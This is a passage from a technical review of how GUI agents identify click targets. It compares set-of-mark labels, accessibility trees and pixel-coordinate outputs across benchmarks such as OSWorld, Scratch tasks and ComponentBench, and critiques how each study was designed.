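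*Is Visual Prompting All You Need?* (Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this, although it uses grid puzzles rather than GUIs. A model sees a picture of a board and must write a path from the start to the exit as a list of cell coordinates. On a plain board, it must work out the coordinates by eye. Other versions print each cell's coordinates inside it, so the model can read them off, much as a GUI agent reads a mark.

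They trained two small Qwen 3 VL models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The labelled boards in this experiment also used words instead of the puzzle's symbols. The table shows the share of 500 test puzzles that each model solved.

| Input | 4B before | 4B after | 8B before | 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain picture | 1.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
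| Labelled picture | 1.4% | 5.2% | 1.2% | 5.8% |
| Text description | 7.8% | 10.8% | 10.0% | 12.8% |

Before training, the labels made almost no difference to these models. After training, both models did clearly better with labels, while training on plain pictures had not helped. Training on the text version, which has no labels to read, also added about 3 points, so most of the gain may come from getting better at the puzzle. The remaining gain is 0.8 points for the smaller model and 1.8 for the larger one, or 4 and 9 puzzles out of 500, which is too few to show that label reading improved.

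### Placement, clutter and image size

Larger models could use the labels without special training. Printing the coordinates in the cells raised Qwen 3.5 27B from 8.2% to 40.0%. Across all seven models in this part of the study, the share of paths that connected the right start and exit rose from 11.8% to around 90%. The labels reduced other kinds of error much less. For example, paths were about as likely as before to run into forbidden cells. Two of the weaker models stayed below 1% with every version of the picture.

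Kaesberg and colleagues also found that some labels made some models worse at identifying the symbols on each board, a task whose answer doesn't include coordinates. Qwen 3.5 27B did worse with row and column numbers along the edge of the board than with no labels. The largest model, Qwen 3.5 397B, did worse with edge numbers plus letters for the start and exit, but printing the coordinates inside the cells raised its accuracy from 87.3% to 98.1%. The placement of labels therefore seems to matter, though an edge number and a cell coordinate also contain different information. Marks on GUI screenshots also help some models and hurt others.

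Labels are much easier to use on a puzzle board than on a web page. The cells are all the same size, they don't overlap, and their coordinates increase in a regular order, so a model that can't read one label can work it out from the labels around it. On a web page, label 7 may mark a button and label 8 a menu on the other side of the screen. Kaesberg and colleagues based their labels on the puzzle's known structure and limit their claims to this benchmark.

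Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) nevertheless rely on that paper in *Realtime-Bench*, which tests GUI agents on web pages and games that keep changing while the agent thinks. To save time, they shrink each screenshot of a 1920 by 1080 desktop to 768 by 432, which would reduce a digit 15 pixels tall to 6 pixels. They cite Kaesberg and colleagues, along with the 2024 paper on the desktop benchmark OSWorld, for the claim that set-of-mark labels preserve grounding at lower resolution with little loss.

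The puzzle results give this only weak support. Lowering the resolution of boards with printed coordinates changed accuracy by −0.4 points for Qwen 3.5 397B and +0.6 points for Gemma 4 31B, both well within the noise. But Kaesberg and colleagues describe adding the coordinates after degrading the board, so the labels may have stayed sharp. If so, the experiment shows that clear labels can make up for a blurred picture. A harness that draws the marks before shrinking the screenshot would blur the labels too.

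A direct test on GUI screenshots would keep the page and boxes fixed and shrink only the digits until the model misreads them. The order of the numbers needs a separate test because harnesses often number elements in page order. An agent trained on such screenshots might guess that the last button of a form has a high number without reading the label. Shuffling the numbers would show whether the agent is guessing, much like the earlier test with new element identifiers.

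### When the centre is the wrong place

The Scratch study shows what can happen after an agent has chosen the right element. Its 83 tasks include repairing a game and building a program that sorts five numbers. In "primitive mode", the agent gets a screenshot and a numbered list of elements, and uses the mouse and keyboard. It can name a target by number or by coordinates, and the prompt tells it to prefer numbers. These aren't strictly set-of-mark labels, because the numbers are in a text list and the paper doesn't describe drawing them on the screenshot. But the harness converts a number to a position in the same way, by taking the centre of the element's rectangle.

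List numbers work well for buttons. But to join two blocks, the user has to drop one close enough to the right edge of the other for them to snap together, and the centre of a block, which is where its list number points, is often too far from that edge. Zhang, Ye and colleagues found that agents frequently gave list numbers for their drags and that the blocks then failed to connect.

The paper's sample list includes a "move steps" block with its corner at (68, 137) and a size of 104 by 40 pixels. Suppose a block of this size were on the canvas with its corner at (310, 124). A drop by number would land at its centre, (362, 144). Under the paper's rules of thumb, a block being attached underneath should line up with the target's left edge and be dropped 15 to 20 pixels below its bottom edge, which here means around (310, 180). The centre is 52 pixels too far right and 36 too high. A value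 that goes into a slot, such as a number of steps, should instead be dropped at the slot's centre, so if the slot has its own entry in the list, its number gives the right position.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both did worse without the list in a test on 24 tasks, even though the numbers had caused these errors. GPT-5 went from four successes (16.67%) to two (8.33%), and Gemini went from two (8.33%) to none. If each of the four categories had six tasks, as the reported figures imply, GPT-5 lost two tasks that involved building a program from nothing, and Gemini lost two that involved fixing a bug. If four results changed purely by chance, all four would go in the same direction one time in eight, so the test is only weak evidence that the list helps.

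It also can't show which part of the list helped. Each entry had a number, the type of element, its text, and its position and size in pixels. With the text, the agent didn't have to read small print in the screenshot, and the text sometimes included the block's internal name, such as `motion_movesteps`. The position let the agent calculate where to drop a block without using the number, as in the example above. A harness could test what the numbers contribute by removing only them and keeping the text and the rectangles. The agent might even do better than with the full list, because it could no longer make the error of dropping a block on the centre by number.

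A separate test of single drags suggests that the drop point is difficult even without the list. Agents worked from screenshots on 60 tasks, each needing only one drag. When the researchers gave GPT-5 the correct starting point, it picked a valid end point in 30.17% of its attempts. It managed about 51% when inserting a block into a slot but only 10% when stacking one block on another. When they gave it the rules of thumb instead, the overall figure was 43.86%, compared with 32.50% with no help. So GPT-5 lacked some knowledge of how Scratch works, which a better way to name elements would not have supplied.

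In the study's other mode, the agent calls commands such as `connect_blocks`, with the numbers of two blocks and a placement such as `stack_after`, and the program handles the drop. GPT-5 solved 62.65% of the 83 tasks this way, compared with 13.25% with mouse and keyboard. The whole difference can't be attributed to dragging, because this mode also replaces the screenshot with a text version of the program. Still, the results show that a number can be enough to identify a block if the command also specifies where the new block should go.

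### Points, regions and raw coordinates

Many ordinary controls have the same problem as Scratch blocks. Clicking the centre of a slider sets it to the middle of its range, and clicking the centre of a map selects whatever happens to be there. *Realtime-Bench* deals with this by having two kinds of mark. A point mark, such as P1, stands for one exact place and suits a button. A region mark, such as R4, stands for an area, and the agent adds a position inside it, written as `R4@u,v`. Both $u$ and $v$ run from 0 to 1000, starting at the region's top left corner. The harness can then calculate the point on the screen as

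$$x = x_0 + \frac{u}{1000}\,w, \qquad y = y_0 + \frac{v}{1000}\,h$$

Suppose a slider has its corner at (200, 300) and measures 300 by 20 pixels. To set it to 80%, the agent writes `R4@800,500`, and the harness clicks at (440, 310). The agent still has to judge a position, but only within the slider, so an error can't put the click outside it.

This limit would be a problem in Scratch. In the earlier example, the correct drop point is below the target block, so coordinates from 0 to 1000 within the block's rectangle can't reach it. A region mark for the whole canvas could include the drop point. If the canvas had its corner at (250, 80) and measured 500 by 600 pixels, the agent would write 120 and 167 to reach (310, 180). But it would have to locate the drop point visually within a large area, which is close to using ordinary coordinates.

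The agent can also use ordinary coordinates, but the prompt tells it to do so only if no suitable mark exists. In a drag, the agent can name one end by a mark and the other by coordinates. Marks are valid only for the screenshot they came with, so the agent can't reuse one from an earlier step.

This flexibility makes the action interface more complicated. The numbers inside a region run from 0 to 1000, while raw coordinates refer to the reduced screenshot, and the harness multiplies those raw coordinates by 2.5 to get desktop pixels. An agent has to distinguish the two scales and recognize when the available marks don't cover its target.

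Tang and colleagues added marks to their benchmark about timing so that grounding would not hold the agents back. Each mark comes with a description of the element and the actions it supports, so the agent doesn't have to rely only on a tiny screenshot. They didn't run a version without marks, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much the design helps. An AI judge sorted 2,326 failed runs by their main cause and attributed 15.8% to errors in carrying out GUI actions, a category that includes badly formatted actions and typing into the wrong field as well as wrong targets. Logging how often agents used point marks, region marks and raw coordinates, and how often each missed, would show where the remaining grounding errors come from.

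## Pixel coordinates

To join two blocks, the Scratch agents had to drop one at a spot that wasn't the centre of any element on their list. An agent that writes coordinates can name that spot, or any other point in the screenshot, but it's difficult to turn what it sees into two fairly exact numbers.

### From image patches to digits

A vision-language model takes in images and text and writes text. It cuts a screenshot into square patches rather than processing it pixel by pixel, and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes what the patch shows. A positional embedding acts as a code for the patch's row and column. The language part of the model takes in these vectors together with the instruction and writes its answer one token at a time, as it would write a sentence.

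Suppose the patches are 32 pixels wide and the target is at (523, 217). The target is in the 17th column and 7th row of patches, in the patch whose top left corner is at (512, 192). To answer "523, 217", the model has to convert the codes for that column and row into the right digits. *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the input doesn't specify this conversion, so the model has to learn it from examples. What it learns often fails on screens larger than those it trained on.

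The usual training method also ignores distance. It rewards the model for giving a high probability to the exact tokens of the reference answer. If the reference x-coordinate for "Submit" is 640 and each digit is a token, then 641 and 940 both have one wrong digit. But a click at 641 still presses the button, while a click at 940 lands 300 pixels away. Wang and colleagues mention one model, Phi-Ground, whose training accounts for numerical distance.

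*GUI-Actor* (2025), which proposes an alternative to digits, raises the related objection that training on a single point penalizes every other answer, even though a click anywhere on the button would work. If the training data gives only the centre of "Submit", a click elsewhere on the button, such as (620, 490), counts as an error.

### Hits, misses and small targets

Most grounding benchmarks count a click as correct if it falls inside the target's box. For a box with its top left corner at $(x_0, y_0)$, width $w$ and height $h$, the click $(x, y)$ is a hit if

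$$x_0 \le x \le x_0 + w \quad \text{and} \quad y_0 \le y \le y_0 + h$$

Every point in the box counts the same, so an error that does no harm on a large button can miss a small icon. Suppose a model always knows which element it wants, and its clicks scatter around the centre in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ pixels in each direction. The chance of a hit is then

$$P(\text{hit}) = \left[2\Phi\!\left(\frac{w}{2\sigma}\right) - 1\right]\left[2\Phi\!\left(\frac{h}{2\sigma}\right) - 1\right]$$

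where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 10$, the model hits the 80 by 40 "Submit" button 95% of the time, an icon 24 pixels square 59% of the time, and a checkbox 12 pixels square only 20% of the time. Halving the scatter would raise the icon to 97% and the checkbox to 59%.

Real targets can be very small compared with the screen. ScreenSpot-Pro is a benchmark of 1,581 tasks on high-resolution screenshots of professional desktop software. *PixelOne* (Tian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divided each screenshot into a four-by-four grid and had a trained model choose a cell. The larger model in the paper chose the cell containing the target's centre 68.75% of the time, but clicking the middle of the chosen cell hit only 1.27% of targets. Even clicking the best of the 16 cell centres every time would have hit only 1.39%.

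The scoring rule can also count a correct click as a miss. In one example from *GUI-Actor*, the instruction is "check shopping cart". The page has clickable "shopping cart" text in the middle and an icon at the top right, but the benchmark accepts only the icon. When one control is inside another, the rule can also count a wrong click as a hit. If the target is a product card with a "like" button in its corner, a click on "like" counts as a hit because it falls inside the card's box.

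### More reach, less guidance

Coordinates don't depend on how well a developer has labelled a page, so an agent can click the nameless settings icon on the expense page if it recognizes the gear. *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do* (Gou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the top million websites that found accessibility errors on 95.9% of home pages, with an average of 56.8 errors per page. Desktop programs and older software often provide no usable structure, according to Wang and colleagues.

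Coordinates also let an agent choose a point within an element, such as the 80% position on the slider in the earlier example. On a drawing canvas, the right place to click may be an empty area that no list of elements would include.

The drawback of pixel coordinates is that the model must choose from every point on the screen. A random pick from a list of 20 elements is right one time in 20, but a random click on the expense page hits "Submit" one time in 288. Small targets are also harder to hit with coordinates, whereas an identifier is as easy to write for a tiny icon as for a large banner. A model that only outputs a point will click somewhere even if its target isn't on the screen, but a list can include "None" as an option.

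In 2024, general-purpose models were bad at giving the pixel coordinates of a target. Gou and colleagues list scores of 16.2% for GPT-4 and 18.3% for GPT-4o on ScreenSpot, a set of 1,272 instructions for phone, desktop and web screens. By 2026, Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, scored 87.81% on the same benchmark without further GUI training, in tests by Tian and colleagues.

### A planner with a trained pointer

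Gou and colleagues addressed the weakness of the 2024 models by splitting the task between two models. Their agent, SeeAct-V, needs only screenshots. As in SeeAct, a planner such as GPT-4 first describes the target element. A second model, UGround, then takes the screenshot and the description and outputs the element's pixel coordinates.

UGround's training data covered about 10 million elements from 1.3 million screenshots. Most of the data came from web pages, because a browser can draw a page and report the exact box of every element. The descriptions covered an element's appearance, position and function, so a "Submit" button might be described as "the button next to Cancel" or "send the expense form". UGround scored 73.3% on ScreenSpot. The training data contained no desktop screenshots, but the model found 82.5% of the text targets and 63.6% of the icons on desktop screens.

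Gou and colleagues then compared SeeAct-V with textual choices and set-of-mark labels on Multimodal-Mind2Web, the version of Mind2Web with screenshots. They took the results for the last two methods from the SeeAct paper. The table gives element accuracy, which doesn't measure whether the operation (click, type or select) was right. GPT-4 was the planner in every row.

| Grounding | New tasks | New websites | New domains | Average |
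|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual choices | 46.4% | 38.0% | 42.4% | 42.3% |
| Set-of-mark labels | 29.6% | 20.1% | 27.0% | 25.6% |
| Coordinates from SeeClick | 29.7% | 28.5% | 30.7% | 29.6% |
| Coordinates from UGround | 45.1% | 44.7% | 44.6% | 44.8% |

Coordinates from UGround beat textual choices by 2.5 points on average, with the biggest advantage on unfamiliar websites, though textual choices were slightly ahead on new tasks. With GPT-4o as the planner, UGround's average rose to 46.8%, but there is no GPT-4o result for textual choices or set-of-mark labels to compare it with.

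These rows differ in more than the representation. The coordinate agent has an additional component trained on millions of GUI elements, while the agent with textual choices has only a small ranker and relies on GPT-4 to pick the element. The SeeAct results also came from an older version of GPT-4, and the marks were tested on only 30 tasks from each set. The coordinate agent saw long pages in blocks of 1280 by 1000 pixels and had to scroll to reach about a fifth of the targets.

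SeeClick, an earlier model that also writes coordinates, did 15 points worse than UGround with the same planner. That is six times the gap between UGround and textual choices, so the table is better evidence of how much the trained model's quality matters than of how well coordinates work as a form of answer. Training can improve list-based agents too, as it did for the small option-picking model in *Prune4Web*.

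A test on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 live phone tasks, is somewhat better controlled because every agent used the same version of GPT-4. The agent that chose from a text list completed 30.6% of the tasks and the UGround agent completed 31.0%, a difference of less than one task. An agent given both marks and the text list completed 25.4%. The inputs still differed, since the list agent read text and the UGround agent saw only screenshots. With GPT-4o as the planner, replacing UGround with a version built on a newer base model raised success from 32.8% to 44.0%.

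Gou and colleagues also examined samples of 60 failures from several test sets. In most failures, the planner had described the wrong element. But on ScreenSpot's phone and desktop screens, UGround was often given the right description and still pointed to the wrong place, mainly because it didn't know what unusual icons meant, such as the stylized dollar sign of the payment app Zelle. A text listing with the app's name would have solved that problem, so some of UGround's errors come from not knowing icons rather than from difficulty with numbers.

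### Taking the coordinates from the app

*D-GARA* tests phone agents both with coordinates they generate themselves and with coordinates from the app's XML structure file. The benchmark has 152 tasks in eight Android apps and checks the final state of the app, so an agent can recover from a wrong click.

The table has two success rates because the benchmark runs the tasks with and without interruptions. In the interrupted runs, the harness displays something like a low-battery warning, a permission request or an update prompt. The agent's response can change what happens next. For example, a map app closes if the agent refuses it location access.

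| Agent | Source of coordinates | Without interruptions | With interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | XML | 80.26% | 68.42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Agent | 45.33% | 41.33% |
| AgentCPM-GUI | XML | 59.87% | 26.97% |
| AgentCPM-GUI | Agent | 56.58% | 19.74% |

Without interruptions, Gemini lost 35 points when it had to supply the coordinates, while AgentCPM-GUI, a smaller model trained to operate phones, lost only 3, or five tasks. This reversed their order. Gemini was 20 points ahead with coordinates from the XML and 11 points behind without them. With interruptions, Gemini stayed ahead in both settings, probably because dealing with an unexpected dialog depends more on planning. (Gemini's two lower figures don't fit 152 tasks but would fit 150, so a couple of runs may be missing.)

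The paper suggests that AgentCPM-GUI's training may have partly taught it to predict coordinates. That is plausible, but the two models differ in much more than their GUI training. Running the same model before and after GUI training, with and without the XML, would test this explanation.

Gemini's loss could come from missing only a small share of its clicks. If a task takes eight clicks and a single miss ruins it, missing about 7% of clicks would lower Gemini's success rate from 80% to 45%. For AgentCPM-GUI, the same calculation gives a miss rate of less than 1%. Agents can sometimes recover from a miss, so the true miss rates may be higher.

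If Gemini had a habit of writing all its coordinates on a scale that the harness misread, almost every click would have missed and its success rate would have been close to zero. It succeeded 45% of the time, so a consistent mismatch is unlikely. Imprecise clicks or occasional lapses in format are better explanations for its failures.

### Markers that help the model write digits

Some researchers keep the digits but make them easier to produce. Wang and colleagues add a short series of tokens, called RULER tokens, to the input. Each one contains a pixel number and has the same position code as the patch that starts at that pixel. They insert one for every eight patches, so with patches 32 pixels wide, the tokens would contain 0, 256, 512, 768 and 1024.

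To write 523, the model can find the marker whose position best matches the target's patch, copy its value, 512, and add 11. The same markers work for the vertical coordinate, where 217 is 0 plus 217. A larger screen has more markers, but the amount to add stays below 256. Even on an 8K display, the markers increase the number of tokens by less than 1%.

This addresses a weakness that Gou and colleagues also noticed. UGround's design didn't generalize to image sizes missing from its training, so they resize screenshots to stay within the trained range. Without resizing, the same button could be harder to locate on a bigger monitor.

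Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B with RULER tokens on UGround's web data and report an improvement from 31.1% to 37.2% on ScreenSpot-Pro, whose screenshots are larger than those in the training data. The 6.1-point gain measures the benefit of the tokens alone only if the 31.1% model had the same training without them. Their paper also proposes a more balanced way to encode rows and columns, but the fine-tuned model doesn't use it.

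### Choosing a patch instead of writing numbers

GUI-Actor does away with the digits. The model still writes its action as text, but where the coordinates would go it writes a special placeholder. An added network, the action head, then compares the model's internal state at the placeholder with every patch of the screenshot. If $z$ is the vector for the placeholder and $z_i$ the vector for patch $i$, both of length $d$, the patch gets the weight

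$$a_i = \frac{\exp(z^\top z_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(z^\top z_j / \sqrt{d})}$$

The weights add up to 1 and form a map of where the target is likely to be. In training, every patch that overlaps the target's box counts as correct. With 32-pixel patches, the expense page has 920, and eight overlap "Submit". The model can give the most weight to any of the eight without being penalized for missing the exact centre.

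*GUI-Actor* includes a close comparison with digits. Both versions start from Qwen2-VL-7B and train on the same data of about a million screenshots.

| Output | ScreenSpot | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits for one point | 85.1% | 87.0% | 15.6% |
| Attention over patches | 88.3% | 89.5% | 40.7% |

GUI-Actor leads the model that writes coordinates as digits by only about 3 points on ordinary screens, but by 25 points on ScreenSpot-Pro. However, that model's 15.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro is low for its kind. The paper also lists UGround's 7B version at 31.1% and UI-TARS-7B at 35.7%, both built on Qwen2-VL-7B. They had different training data, and UI-TARS had much more of it, so a model that writes digits can come within 5 points of GUI-Actor with enough training.

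Another experiment gives more direct evidence on whether a model can't locate a target or just can't express the location as coordinates. The researchers froze Qwen2-VL-7B and trained only the new parts, which have around 103 million parameters. The original model, which writes coordinates as digits, scored 55.3% on ScreenSpot and 1.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro. With the new action head, it scored 73.5% and 22.9%. The visual patch features came from the same frozen model, so they must have contained information about the target's location that the model couldn't turn into correct digits. But the action head may have learned some of the grounding itself, because it has its own attention layer and was trained on the same large dataset.

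A target may fill only a corner of a patch, so Tian and colleagues have PixelOne choose a patch first and then a pixel inside it. They start from VideoJEV, a model that scores written options, and train a "teacher" to find targets through a series of choices between written options. The teacher chooses a row and a column on a four-by-four grid, zooms in on the two most promising cells, and repeats the process twice with eight-by-eight grids.

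The final model, the "student", starts with the teacher's weights and also learns from the probabilities the teacher gave to different regions. The part that scored written options now scores each 32-by-32-pixel patch of the full-size screenshot, and a second small network scores the 1,024 pixels in the highest-scoring patch. The model clicks the pixel with the highest score. This replaces the search and takes one pass through the model, whereas a model that writes coordinates as digits needs another pass for each token.

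The click goes to the single most probable pixel, so a high total probability on the target isn't enough. If ten pixels on the target have 9% each and one pixel outside has 10%, the click misses even though the target has 90% of the probability. Tian and colleagues therefore train the model to rank target pixels above the other pixels in the same patch. With the choice of patch held fixed, this improved accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro by 4.1 points.

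The closest comparison with digit output uses PixelOne's base models, Qwen3.5-4B and the larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The table shows average accuracy over four grounding benchmarks and average time per click.

| Model | Output | Added GUI training | Accuracy | Seconds per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Digits | None | 72.54% | 1.50 |
| PixelOne-4B | Patch, then pixel | Yes | 74.15% | 0.32 |
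| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Digits | None | 80.41% | 2.32 |
| PixelOne-35B-A3B | Patch, then pixel | Yes | 79.17% | 0.42 |

PixelOne was about five times as fast, as one would expect from a single pass. The accuracy figures don't show that choosing pixels is better than writing digits. PixelOne was trained on more than 200,000 GUI targets that the base models didn't get, and the larger version was still slightly less accurate. A fair comparison would require training the same base model to write digits for the same targets.

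PixelOne-Pro, whose training updates the whole model using 500,000 targets, reached 83.77% accuracy at the larger size. UI-Venus-2-9B, which writes coordinates as digits, had the highest accuracy in the main comparison, at 84.96%. It wasn't much slower, taking 0.58 seconds per click compared with 0.43 for PixelOne-Pro.

Tian and colleagues also combined the two methods. They used the larger PixelOne's click to crop a window of up to 1536 by 1536 pixels, doubled its size, and asked the base model to write coordinates within it. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the base model's accuracy rose from 59.96% with the full screenshot to 74.32% with the window, while PixelOne alone scored 63.50%. PixelOne's click had narrowed the search area, and the window contained the target's centre 92% of the time. But the base model had no new training and still wrote coordinates as digits, so many of its misses on the full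 screenshot came from the difficulty of finding a small target on a large screen.

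## The same tasks under different action interfaces

In 2024, models did badly at operating a desktop computer however they named their targets. In *OSWORLD*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave them 369 tasks on Ubuntu, with a limit of 15 steps, and varied the input. Models had to answer in coordinates when they got a screenshot, with or without the accessibility tree, but gave the label's number when they got set-of-mark labels. The table shows the success rates of four models.

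| Model | Screenshot, coordinates | Screenshot and tree, coordinates | Marks, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 5.26% | 12.17% | 11.77% |
| GPT-4o | 5.03% | 11.21% | 4.59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.40% | 5.10% | 7.79% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.42% | 4.41% | 6.72% |

The accessibility tree more than doubled the scores of GPT-4V and GPT-4o but did not improve Gemini's. Of the three interfaces, set-of-mark labels gave Gemini and Claude their best scores and GPT-4o its worst. However, one percentage point is only about four tasks. People completed 72.36% of the tasks.

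These scores are long out of date. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) announced a new version of the benchmark, and Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% without an accessibility tree in August 2026. The interface could matter less, or differently, for models that can already work from screenshots. ComponentBench, a 2026 benchmark, has the most detailed results on this.

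### One control at a time

Guan and colleagues built ComponentBench from short tasks that each test one type of control, such as a date picker, a slider or a table with filters. It covers 97 types with 30 tasks each, or 2,910 tasks. Language models wrote the task specifications and the web pages. A person then did every task twice, and the researchers fixed the broken ones. The person's recorded solutions take 2.7 steps and 4.8 seconds on average, while agents are allowed up to 20 steps.

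One page has three similar tables, called Orders, Invoices and Payouts. The agent must filter the Invoices table for late payments in euros and then press that table's "Apply" button. It fails if it filters the wrong table, or if it sets the right filters but doesn't press "Apply". The page leaves out the hidden codes that developers use for testing, which might otherwise give the agent hints.

Because the tasks are short, an agent has little planning to do, and other errors are less likely to hide a difference between interfaces. But the results provide little evidence about long tasks.

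Three of the four modes run in the same BrowserGym harness. In tree mode, the agent sees a plain screenshot and the accessibility tree, and in marks mode it sees a screenshot with numbered boxes. It answers with identifiers in both. In pixel mode, it sees only the plain screenshot and answers with coordinates.

The harness accepts coordinates on each model's usual scale and converts them where necessary, so a difference in scale shouldn't lower the pixel scores.

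The fourth mode, Browser-Use, isn't directly comparable with the others because it has a higher action limit (up to 80) and gives the agent information from the DOM and a larger set of tools. Any of these differences could explain a better result. Running it with one action per turn would at least remove the difference in action limits.

### Six models in every mode

The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model passed.

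| Model | Tree | Marks | Pixels | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6 | 87.1 | 85.4 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 77.0 | 83.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7 | 73.5 | 63.3 | 87.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1 | 78.5 | 48.9 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1 | 74.7 | 77.1 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0 | 54.4 | 50.5 | 78.8 |

Guan and colleagues estimate the uncertainty from the choice of tasks at no more than 1.9 points either way for each figure. They also ran four of the models twice on 278 of the tasks, both with pixels and with Browser-Use, and pass rates differed by at most 1.4 points between runs. Gemini 3 Flash scored 1.7 points higher with marks than with pixels, which is therefore too small a difference to mean much, but noise doesn't explain the large gaps in the table.

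Five of the six models lost between 2.5 and 4.6 points when they switched from the tree to marks, and the sixth, Qwen, lost 22.6. The effects of switching from marks to pixels varied more, from a loss of 29.6 points for GPT-5 mini to a gain of 6.8 for GPT-5.4.

Qwen and GPT-5 mini both score far lower with a plain screenshot and pixel coordinates than with the text tree. Most of Qwen's drop comes when the text is removed, even though it can still answer with identifiers. GPT-5 mini scores almost as well without the text as long as it has numbered boxes, but its score falls sharply when it has to find the target in a plain screenshot and write coordinates.

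A seventh model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, passed only 12.6% of the tasks. It's a small open model trained to operate GUIs. Guan and colleagues tested it only with pixels and in its own harness, which matches its training in how it resizes screenshots, converts coordinates and presents earlier turns. The low score is therefore not evidence that a trained agent fails on an unfamiliar interface. In nearly all its failures, the model ran out of steps, which could have many causes. Testing the effect of a different interface would require running UI-TARS in the shared harness too and comparing the two scores.

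On the project's website, ComponentBench's *Model Comparison* gives average pass rates of 81.3% with the tree and 60.2% with pixels, a gap of 21 points. The pixel average includes UI-TARS, which has no tree score. Without it, the pixel average for the six models in the table is 68.2%, and the gap is 13 points.

### Why GPT-5 mini fell and GPT-5.4 didn't

GPT-5 mini's step counts suggest that it often misses its target when it has to write coordinates. With the tree, it solved 66.6% of all tasks in no more steps than the person took, compared with 63.2% with marks and 19.0% with pixels. About a fifth of its successes with pixels took more than five times as many steps as the person needed. These results would fit an agent that clicks in the wrong place, notices this in the next screenshot and tries again.

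Some misses are hard to undo. In one task, GPT-5 mini had to drag the role "Editor" from a list of available roles to a list of assigned ones. It chose the right action and the right role, but it started the drag one row too high and moved "Admin" instead. It later moved "Editor" as well but never took "Admin" back out, so the task failed.

GPT-5.4 mini, a newer small model from OpenAI, scored 28 points higher than GPT-5 mini with pixel coordinates but 4 points lower with the tree. So GPT-5 mini's weakness with pixel coordinates isn't a general limit on small models. OpenAI may have trained the newer model more on locating things in screenshots, but we can't tell from the benchmark results.

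For GPT-5.4, set-of-mark labels lowered the pass rate by 6.8 points compared with pixel coordinates (95% interval 5.3 to 8.3). Guan and colleagues suggest that the boxes add clutter, and that choosing a number is an unnecessary step for a model that can already point accurately.

Most of the 6.8-point loss with marks must come from controls other than drag-and-drop, though a number may not express a drag precisely enough. Drag-and-drop accounts for only 120 of the 2,910 tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed 63% of those with pixels. Failing all of them with marks would explain only 2.6 points.

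In tree mode, GPT-5.4 gets the same kind of plain screenshot as in pixel mode, plus the text, yet it scored 2.3 points lower. No boxes cover the screen and no information is missing, so either the long text distracts it or answering with identifiers prevents it from doing something that it can do with coordinates. The difference is small enough to treat with some caution. GPT-5.4 was also less efficient with pixels, solving 48.1% of tasks within the number of steps the person took, compared with 56.5% with the tree. Its total was higher with pixels because it solved more of the other tasks in a larger number of steps.

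Guan and colleagues called all the GPT models through the ordinary chat interface rather than the one OpenAI offers for controlling computers, and BrowserGym's screenshots don't show a mouse pointer. They acknowledge that their results may therefore underestimate how well the models would do in their native set-up.

### When the page gets crowded

Whether GPT-5.4 does better with pixels or the tree depends on how cluttered the page is. On pages without clutter, it passed 86.1% of tasks with pixels and 81.6% with the tree. On pages with medium clutter, it passed 72.6% with pixels and 82.3% with the tree.

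The overall ranking of the two modes therefore depends on the mix of pages. ComponentBench has 1,751 tasks without clutter and 339 with medium clutter, a mix that favors pixels. In a benchmark with only these two kinds of page, the modes would tie if about 32% of the tasks had medium clutter, since 4.5 × 0.68 is about the same as 9.7 × 0.32. Above that share, the same experiment would have shown GPT-5.4 working better with the tree.

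Averaged across models, medium clutter lowered the pass rate by 14.3 points with pixels and 0.2 points with the accessibility tree. Compact spacing lowered it by 13.6 points with pixels and 4.5 with the tree. Crowding a page adds wrong places to click but doesn't make a line in the tree harder to copy.

The cluttered and uncluttered pages contain different tasks, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of clutter; the tasks with clutter might be harder in other ways. The tree scores hardly changed, which makes this less likely, but a task could be harder only for an agent that relies on vision. A stricter test would run every task with and without the clutter.

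The gap between tree and pixels is also wider on tasks that their writers meant to be harder. The average pass rate was 87.7% with the tree and 83.0% with pixels on the easiest tasks, and 71.4% and 49.5% on the hardest.

### Dragging, sliders and editors

The type of control changes the ranking too. These are average pass rates for the six models, in percent, for some of the 14 families of controls:

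| Family | Tree | Marks | Pixels | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drag-and-drop | 72.1 | 31.8 | 57.4 | 29.7 |
| Sliders and other continuous controls | 53.8 | 53.9 | 56.2 | 74.0 |
| Advanced editors | 67.8 | 49.7 | 46.4 | 83.6 |
| Date and time | 76.2 | 65.8 | 59.4 | 83.4 |
| Buttons, links and navigation | 96.1 | 89.9 | 83.1 | 97.3 |

On drag-and-drop tasks, the agent scored 40 points higher with the tree than with marks. It answers with identifiers in both modes, so the gap must come from what it sees. The harness may not draw boxes around everything the agent needs to drag. Guan and colleagues found that success on window splitters, which belong to another family but also require dragging, depended on whether the agent's input showed the separator as a control. The tree might also show another way to do the task, such as moving a list item with the keyboard. Counting how many drag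 targets had a box would be a simple check of the first explanation.

Browser-Use did worst of the three interfaces on drag-and-drop tasks, despite its extra tools and actions. GPT-5.4 passed 55% of these tasks with Browser-Use, 63% with pixels and 70% with the tree. According to Guan and colleagues, Browser-Use's DOM-level actions can't reproduce a real drag, such as moving a card between columns on a Kanban board.

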